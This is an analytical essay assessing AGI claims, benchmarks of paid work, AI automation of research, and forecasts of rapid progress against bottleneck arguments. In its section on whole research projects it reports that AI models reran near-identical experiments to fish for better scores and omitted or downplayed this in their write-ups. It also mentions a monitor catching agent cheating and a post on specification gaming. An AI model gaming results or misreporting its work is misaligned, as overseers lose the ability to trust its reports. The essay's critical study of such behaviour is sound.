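GPT-5's scores for individual abilities are more useful than its total of 57. The equal weights are a choice, and the total does not mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI. The model got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A person with those scores could pass a university exam but would forget every new colleague overnight. Without the ability to store long-term memories, a model can't get more than 90, however good it becomes at everything else.

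Later models have clearly improved on parts of this list. In one test, the model must find the right one of eight similar passages hidden in a very long conversation. In conversations of half a million to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. This is evidence about memory within a task, but not about memory that lasts for months. A few separate results also can't be added up into a new total.

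OpenAI has also given GPT-6 Astra a way to work around the gap. In the programming tool Codex, the model can keep notes when a conversation gets too long for its memory, and can search the earlier parts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they can hide a missing ability. Someone who tests the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, might give the system some credit for the notes. Notes work well for facts, such as why an earlier repair failed, but are probably much less useful for a skill that takes months of practice, such as playing the violin.

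### Paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, so tests of paid work are the most relevant to Brockman's claim. Two such tests from autumn 2025 produced very different results.

OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 work tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

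The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including architectural drawings, animated videos and computer games. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%.

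Both results can be right because the tasks and pass marks differ. GDPval tasks took experts about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects averaged about 29. Many GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet, which language models produce well, whereas a freelance project may need video, sound and 3D models that all match. A flaw can also matter less in GDPval, where a report with one weak section may still beat a colleague's report, but a client will usually reject a video that stops halfway through.

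The length of the projects alone could explain much of the difference. Suppose a project has ten parts, the AI does each part acceptably 80% of the time, and one bad part ruins the whole. If the failures are independent, the AI completes only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of such projects, so it would look nearly useless on a test of whole projects even if it looked like a competent professional on a test of separate parts.

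Neither test covers all paid work. GDPval leaves out occupations that are mainly physical, and its tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, though finding out what a client wants is often a large part of a job. The freelance projects leave out most ordinary employment, such as running a department or looking after customers for years.

These scores are also too old to settle whether GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's standard. The 2.5% figure predates the model by almost a year and very probably understates what it can do, given that OpenAI has shown it working in 3D design programs. The news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for the model. The omission is strange because OpenAI defines AGI by economic value and created the test. GPT-6 Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench was more than double its predecessor's score, but still suggests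 that it often fails at professional tasks.

### Physical work and robots

Most definitions of AGI exclude physical work. Chen and colleagues defend this by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech but was no less intelligent. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues first defined AGI as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks, and some of those involve controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, similarly complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The complaint matters in practice because a highly intelligent system could still be unable to do a plumber's job.

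Robot makers have started to build general-purpose models. They usually take a model trained on images and text and train it further to produce movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The same year, Google DeepMind adapted its language model to create Gemini Robotics, which controlled robot arms that could fold paper and pack a lunch.

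These are signs of breadth, since earlier industrial robots mostly repeated one movement in one place. But tidying some unfamiliar rooms takes a far narrower range of skills than nursing or electrical work. Progress may be slower than in mathematics, because the internet has far fewer recordings of robot movements than pages of text, and a failed attempt can break something. Simulations help, though soft or slippery objects are hard to simulate accurately.

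### Which definitions of AGI the evidence meets

GPT-6 Astra easily meets the loosest definitions of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that a system is an AGI if it can attempt a very wide range of tasks. By that definition, AGI has existed for years and GPT-6 Astra did not begin the AGI era. It also meets the standard of Chen and colleagues, who thought earlier models already met it.

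GPT-6 Astra may well meet the "Competent" level on the scale by Morris and colleagues, which requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Earlier models' GDPval results suggest this for document work, and Astra's results on the ARC games suggest that it can learn some new skills quickly. However, nobody has fixed the full list of tasks, and success at short games is weak evidence that a model can learn a profession.

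The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is harder to satisfy because it requires long-term memory as well as strong reasoning. A model whose weights stay fixed after training doesn't meet this requirement unless notes count as memory. The lack of long-term memory would probably also disqualify it under Hassabis's definition, which requires all the cognitive capabilities that people have.

Nothing published about GPT-6 Astra comes close to showing that it meets the economic standard in OpenAI's Charter. Physical jobs are a large part of the economy. Even for desk jobs, someone would need to give the model whole projects across many occupations, let it work unsupervised for weeks and compare the results with those of ordinary employees.

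## Tests of AI on open-ended research

Research consists largely of long, loosely defined projects, which most tests of AI leave out. A researcher has to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, notice when an approach has failed and judge whether the result is worth publishing. Mathematicians had chosen the famous conjectures that AI proved in 2026 long before, and they agreed on what would count as an answer. Research on AI itself is an especially important case because a system that could do it might speed up its own improvement.

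### Good's feedback loop

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Whether progress explodes depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose AI does all AI research, and the first doubling of its research speed takes 12 months. The AI then works twice as fast, so if the second doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the first, it will take 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months. If it requires three times as much work, it will take 18 months. The table continues both patterns.

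| Doubling | Each takes 1.5 times the work of the last | Each takes 3 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 40.5 months |

In the middle column, the total never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are. In the last column, progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the work. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

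The example also assumes that every part of research speeds up together. AI researchers need computer chips to run experiments, and thinking faster doesn't provide more chips. If experiments on a fixed number of chips take six of the first 12 months, and later doublings need at least as many experiments, no doubling can take less than six months. A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, so good judgement can partly make up for a shortage of computing power.

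Anson Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and recommend experiments as the best way to improve them.

AI can speed up AI research before it can do all of it, so the present version of the argument doesn't require an ultraintelligent machine. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) points out that AI systems already write and check much of the code that AI researchers use. It also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In 2022, the longest tasks that models completed half the time were ones that take a skilled person about 30 seconds. By early 2026, they were tasks that take about 12 hours.

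The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a more direct example, in which Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its incremental research. That small share could still matter a great deal if it includes the decisions about which projects to start.

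### Whole research projects

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to beat a strong older method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

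Judged generously, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded changes that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. A person would have to check all of this work, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

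The training data of two newer models probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the human result, so these models seem to have difficulty carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

However, SDPO is a demanding standard. Epoch AI chose it because it had worked, and many human projects produce nothing comparable. No human team unaware of SDPO attempted the same task with 3,000 hours of chip time, so the test doesn't show how often people would succeed.

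*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model's incoming data no longer resemble the data it was built for, as can happen when a model for assessing loan applications is used during a recession.

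An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then graded its papers as if reviewing them for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the detection paper a 1, both rejections.

The agents started fairly well. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas, and they repaired broken software, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. But they gave up on their best ideas after small, weak tests. In the detection project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, a human researcher on the project, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

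The agents regularly sent drafts to a second AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both had more than half of the $3,000 left at the end.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and the model failed in similar ways. It used some better data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

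Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. However, before the experiment, 12 of the co-authors gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a paper good enough to accept, and nearly all of them expected engineering failures that didn't happen.

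Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. The same limits may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues note that the system's developers submitted three papers and only one scored above the threshold. If each paper had an independent 70% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass was 97%. One success is therefore very weak evidence that the system does good research.

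### Research with a score to improve

Agents do much better when a program can score their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Researchers already had benchmarks for all ten.

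Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its score. They also shared their results, so one agent could build on another's method.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

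If a model began at 40% and a method raised it to 70%, the share was 0.3/0.6, or one half. The agents aimed to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 on two benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. A method that produced no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by working on only the easiest benchmarks.

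The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so it is unlikely that the agents had merely found tricks for particular tests. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model costs, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

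This was a very uneven contest, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The people couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. An experienced researcher would normally expect a first attempt to fail, and then fix it.

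In a second, more informative comparison, the researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents improve them. These runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems with good benchmarks, the agents apparently gained little from an expert's suggestion of where to start.

Other tests with automatic scores also favour AI. In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let 18 models work on a version of this task in 153 runs of up to eight days, and Kirgis and colleagues report that agents beat the human baseline. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, describes a test on a similar race to train an image classifier.

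The kind of improvement matters for Good's loop. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares research to picking fruit, with AI systems collecting the fruit within easy reach. It gives Muon, a training method that people developed in 2024, as an example of a deeper improvement. Muon cut the time for the nanoGPT task by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. By contrast, an AI system made part of AlphaFold's software more than 15% faster in January 2026. Experts found its strategy similar to the best human ones but better executed.

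Both gains are useful, but the easy ones may run out. If AI could only exploit known ideas more thoroughly, each round of improvement would make the next harder, as in the last column of the table of doublings. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes how AI could avoid this. Progress on each type of task eventually slows, but if models keep gaining the ability to do new types of task, rapid gains in one can begin as those in another end.

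### Choosing questions and judging ideas

Researchers make many decisions before there is anything to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one. The paper estimates that human researchers would agree with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

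Guessing would score 50% on average. With 92 pairs, it would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Models seem to be better at planning a study than at choosing its question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also cite broader analyses of "experimental research taste", which found that since December 2025 AI has become twice as good at directing its own research every three months, and that it has overtaken the human experts used for comparison. If that continues, it would weaken one of the main limits on Good's loop.

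In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often matched the researchers' broad directions but did much worse on the specific approaches. But the test rewards predicting what people will do, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

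### What scientists thought of AI's hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of AI's research ideas, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints, papers that researchers post before formal review, and used an AI model to extract the scientific puzzle in each. Language models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and its background, without seeing the authors' own. Each author received five of these and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them.

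In total, 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Average ratings were in the middle of the scale in every field.

- Medical researchers were the most willing to pursue the ideas, by about 8% compared with social scientists.
- Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, although the differences between fields were small. Their lower willingness to pursue the ideas came mostly from senior researchers.
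- In biology and medicine, researchers were especially likely to prefer hypotheses that they thought were probably true. Social scientists cared less about this.
- Only 3% of the preprints were in chemistry, so the study says relatively little about that field.

The models' clearest weakness was in proposing null hypotheses, which here means predictions that an expected effect is absent, such as that a popular supplement doesn't improve memory. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Agents with live web search had the same problem.

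Null hypotheses are rare but can be very important. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of the Earth's motion through the "ether" that physicists expected, and physicists later abandoned the ether. Bao and colleagues concede that the comparison with people is imperfect, because the human authors had their own experience and preliminary results, which may already have suggested that an effect was missing.

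The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI and didn't rate human hypotheses in the same way, so the study can't show whether AI's ideas were better or worse overall than people's. In an earlier comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts on language processing rated AI ideas at 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and human ideas at 4.84. But an idea that looks novel on paper may still fail when tested.

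The models in the larger study are also old. They came from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek but not Anthropic, and only seven of the 26 were reasoning models. Bao and colleagues also had three models from 2025 judge the hypotheses. These models gave nearly every hypothesis a fairly good score, whereas the scientists rated weak ones harshly.

Models without reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses, while reasoning models proposed hypotheses as varied as those from people. Both types proposed too few null hypotheses.

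### Collins on language and scientific communities

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that the difficulty is more fundamental. Computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where people have already agreed on the objects, the rules and what counts as data. He includes chess, mathematics and much of molecular biology, which he calls "hypernormal" science. In the 1980s a program named BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it received data that already fitted them, whereas Kepler had to work out which measurements mattered.

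In the rest of science, Collins argues, researchers have to decide together what to look for and what counts as a result, and they develop new language as they do so. For example, the botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, and biologists argued for decades about what it referred to. For Collins, this kind of intelligence belongs to groups rather than individual brains. People acquire it by living and working in a group, whereas language models only imitate the group's language from text.

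The failures in the two NeurIPS projects fit this account quite well. The agents could do the technical work but didn't know which experiments their field would find convincing, something researchers learn largely from colleagues.

One reply is that a scientific community can adopt an idea whatever its source. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances, mathematicians used the model's idea in their own papers. An AI could similarly propose a new concept in biology, and people could debate it, refine it and add it to their vocabulary. The discovery would still depend on a community, but the AI would have contributed an essential part.

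Another reply is that AI systems may take part in communities themselves. The agents that worked on alignment failures read one another's results and built on them. Their community was very limited, since they were all copies of one model and someone else had set their goal. Today's models also lack lasting memory, so they can't become members the way a graduate student does. But this limit comes from how developers build them, and future systems may keep learning.

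Collins's argument is strongest against the idea that reading more papers will be enough for machines to do frontier science. It doesn't show that they never can, and Collins himself answers "Not yet" to the question of whether anyone can build a machine that fully imitates human intelligence.

### Are the weak results temporary?

The models in these tests may have been too weak. Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested Opus 4.8, and developers have since released several stronger models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that an AI failed every task when a colleague tried to automate his own research job in February. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were meeting an average of 65% of the requirements on a larger set of Epoch AI's real tasks, including planning research projects. The improvement was probably large, but its size is uncertain because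 the tasks and scoring differed.

Newer models still fall short on some research tasks. GPT-6 Astra couldn't match SDPO even when it apparently knew the method. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that in November five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges that required them to design their own experiments and measures of success.

A lack of suitable training could explain this uneven progress. A developer can reward a model for every correct proof, but has no equally simple signal for a good research question. Bao and colleagues provide some evidence that such a signal would help. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the scientists' ratings, then gave it pairs of hypotheses and asked which one a scientist had found more novel. The biology version chose correctly 69% of the time. The best of their 2025 judges was right about novelty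 only 43% of the time across all fields, although it had web search. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agree with each other about 61% of the time.

So a model can learn some of today's scientific taste from experts' judgements. Developers could use such a model as a judge to train research agents, but the agents might learn to write proposals that experts like rather than ones that lead to discoveries. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a similar problem in safety research, where work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

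The shortage of null hypotheses may also come from the training data, which contains few failed experiments because scientists seldom publish them. The later stages of training can make a model overly agreeable, but Bao and colleagues found that models without those stages did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. This suggests that the published literature is the cause, so training on laboratory notebooks and records of failed projects might help.

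A lack of training signals explains more of these results than a permanent limit does. Models succeed at research that a program can score, and they have learned some taste when experts supplied ratings. Part of the rest, particularly in experimental design, is due to tests that used old models. The explanation is least certain for choosing research questions. A field can take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, so a developer who wanted to train models on real outcomes would have to wait a long time for the data or rely on past cases that the models may already have read about.

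## The forecast of a century's progress in a decade, and the bottleneck reply

Some forecasters expect that if AI overcomes its remaining weaknesses in research and can do all the thinking as well as the best scientists, the world will make about a century of scientific and technological progress in ten years. Their main critics also expect AI to bring great changes, but over several decades, because more thinking can't replace every step in research or the economy. Cells still have to grow, patients have to try new drugs, and companies have to change how they work.

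### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory staff, and could work alone for weeks.

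Amodei compares this to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" because the model could be copied and would work quickly. Training a large model takes so many chips that the same chips can later run millions of copies of it. He expects each copy to take in information and act 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies could work on separate problems or divide one problem between them.

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He says the results could include eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to about 150.

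Amodei, a former researcher in biology and neuroscience, argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. There is perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, such as gene editing with CRISPR. He guesses that enough talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and because many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

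The CRISPR delay is good evidence for Amodei's argument, because the lack of an idea held biologists back. His point about skill is weaker, since a scientist who has had one success usually gets more money, staff and equipment for the next project. The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says.

He doesn't think intelligence removes every limit. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would have the same problem. Other limits he lists are the speed of the physical world, the unpredictability of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

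### Counting research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar forecast for technology as a whole, starting from the growth in AI labour. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of work a model of given ability can do per unit of computing power grows about 10-fold. Together these allow 25 times as much AI work each year, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows about 4% a year, so AI effort is growing 600 times as fast.

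This growth makes little difference to science while AI does only a small part of the research. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research effort will probably match all human research effort within two decades. A year after that, at the same growth rates, the combined total would be 13 times as large. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as the world's roughly ten million researchers.

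Ten times as much research effort would speed up progress less than tenfold, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work and discoveries get harder as a field advances. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the pace known as Moore's Law, now takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, according to work cited by the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade.

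| | Growth in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | 600-fold |
| Needed if experiments and equipment slow progress | 10,000-fold |
| Their conservative forecast | 10 million-fold |
| Their aggressive forecast | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative forecast assumes that companies can't make training runs any larger and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Even so, research effort grows a thousand times more than the forecasters think is needed for a century's progress in a decade.

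That margin is less reassuring than it looks. The allowance for slow experiments is an assumption, and it relies on extra thinking always making up for a shortage of experiments. The forecast also assumes that more copies mean more research ability. In the tests of open-ended research, agents gave up on their best ideas after small, weak experiments, and a million copies of the same model could easily all make that mistake.

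MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AIs that do research to have advantages besides their numbers. A model could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that people discovered only five years ago. It could also be an expert in many sciences at once and notice connections that specialists miss. Like Drexler's self-driving cars, all copies of a model would share whatever it learned in training. However, today's copies can pass on what they learn during a job only through notes or later training.

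### A ten-month project

To see the effect of slow experiments, suppose a single project takes ten months, six of thinking and four of laboratory work.

| Change | Thinking | Laboratory work | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | – |
| Thinking is 10 times faster | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2-fold |
| Thinking is instant | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5-fold |
| Thinking is 10 times faster and laboratory work halves | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.8-fold |
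| Thinking is 10 times faster and laboratory work falls by 90% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 10-fold |

Once thinking is ten times faster, making it instant saves only about another 18 days, while halving the laboratory work saves two months. A tenfold overall speed-up requires laboratory work to become about ten times faster too.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the four months in the laboratory. Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to shorten them. AI might find a way to use cells in a dish to learn what now requires live animals, or replace some experiments with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if experiments became the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing and designing the most useful ones. The critics reply that much of the waiting comes from biology, equipment and rules, which better planning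 would change only a little.

They also disagree about how many projects can run at once. If AI ran ten of these projects in parallel, each taking 4.6 months, it would finish projects at about 22 times the original rate, but it would need ten laboratories instead of one. Parallel work doesn't help when each project needs the results of the one before, so five such projects would still take 23 months, compared with 50 today. Amodei's forecast depends heavily on his belief that most major discoveries are independent.

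The economist Benjamin Jones turns this kind of example into a general model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. In the ten-month project, AI performs tasks that take up 60% of the time and speeds them up tenfold. Jones presents the model as a way to measure what Amodei calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", so the two sides could in principle both use it and disagree only about the numbers.

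### AI as normal technology

The example ends with the research project, but people benefit only when they use the results. This is the main concern of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI's large effects on society to take decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

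They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt them, and organisations and laws gradually adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. A model might read X-rays perfectly, for example, but a company would still have to build a product around it, a regulator approve that product, and hospitals reorganise their work before patients noticed any difference.

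*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that AI rarely deals with the real bottleneck. Earlier technology has already sped up many of the easy steps, and the remaining ones are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. Competition can also cancel out the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, neither side is better off.

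Adoption can be slower than the number of users suggests. According to early figures in Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Even if AI had doubled output in those hours, total output would have risen by at most 3.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that almost a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models were released, less than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. But that changed quickly once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so a single product update can remove some barriers to adoption.

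In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes the claim that safety rules will keep adoption slow in important areas. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, points out that a leading social media site released an untested update to its chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler". This shows that companies can be reckless where few rules apply, but it is much weaker evidence about medicines or aircraft, which a company can't legally release untested.

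Narayanan and Kapoor's position is hard to test with news about AI models. They say a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology advances quickly. The proofs of autumn 2026 therefore don't count against them, though a sudden rise in new medicines or economic growth would. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

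### Bottlenecks as problems to solve

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give more weight to what advanced AI could achieve. They call it transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck and people who want to protect existing institutions from change.

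Kapoor and colleagues' main example is clinical trials. Believers in superintelligence say it will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that testing drugs on people takes years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the bottleneck, but think they should also ask what prevents researchers from testing more drugs by computer simulation and how regulators could work differently.

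Kapoor and colleagues cite *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the first attitude, which they say often ignores bottlenecks. This is unfair to Amodei, who discusses clinical trials at some length. He thinks trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy but mostly because so many drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need a very large trial to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects.

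The arithmetic supports Amodei's point about trial size. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. He also notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks that taking about a year per drug, with many in development at once, would be fast enough for his forecast.

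COVID was spreading quickly during the vaccine trials, so researchers could soon see that fewer vaccinated people were falling ill. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to wait until some of the untreated patients develop it, which can take many years even if the drug works perfectly. A large effect therefore reduces the number of patients a trial needs more than it shortens the trial. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing, and hopes that researchers will find reliable early signs of ageing, which would let them judge a drug without waiting for people to grow old.

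Both sides want faster trials. Amodei expects AI to do much of the work needed to overcome the obstacles, including by improving the trial system. Kapoor and colleagues think the pace depends more on whether people choose to reform their institutions.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists make a similar argument about growth. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and the crew would have died even if every other part had been flawless. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains how they have applied this idea of "weak links" to the whole economy, where one poor component can limit the value of all the others.

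Computers are the usual example of how bottlenecks limit progress. According to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. American economic growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Computers can do huge calculations quickly, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth doing.

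Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti put numbers on this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They ask what would happen if AI could do some set of tasks with infinite productivity while everything else stayed the same. If s is the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks, total output rises by this factor:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. It is close to 0 for wheels and car bodies, because extra wheels are useless without a body. If σ is 1 or above, unlimited output in one task would make total output unlimited.

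The table applies the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, and to half of all human labour, which makes up about a third.

| Value of σ | Infinite productivity in software | Infinite productivity in half of all labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

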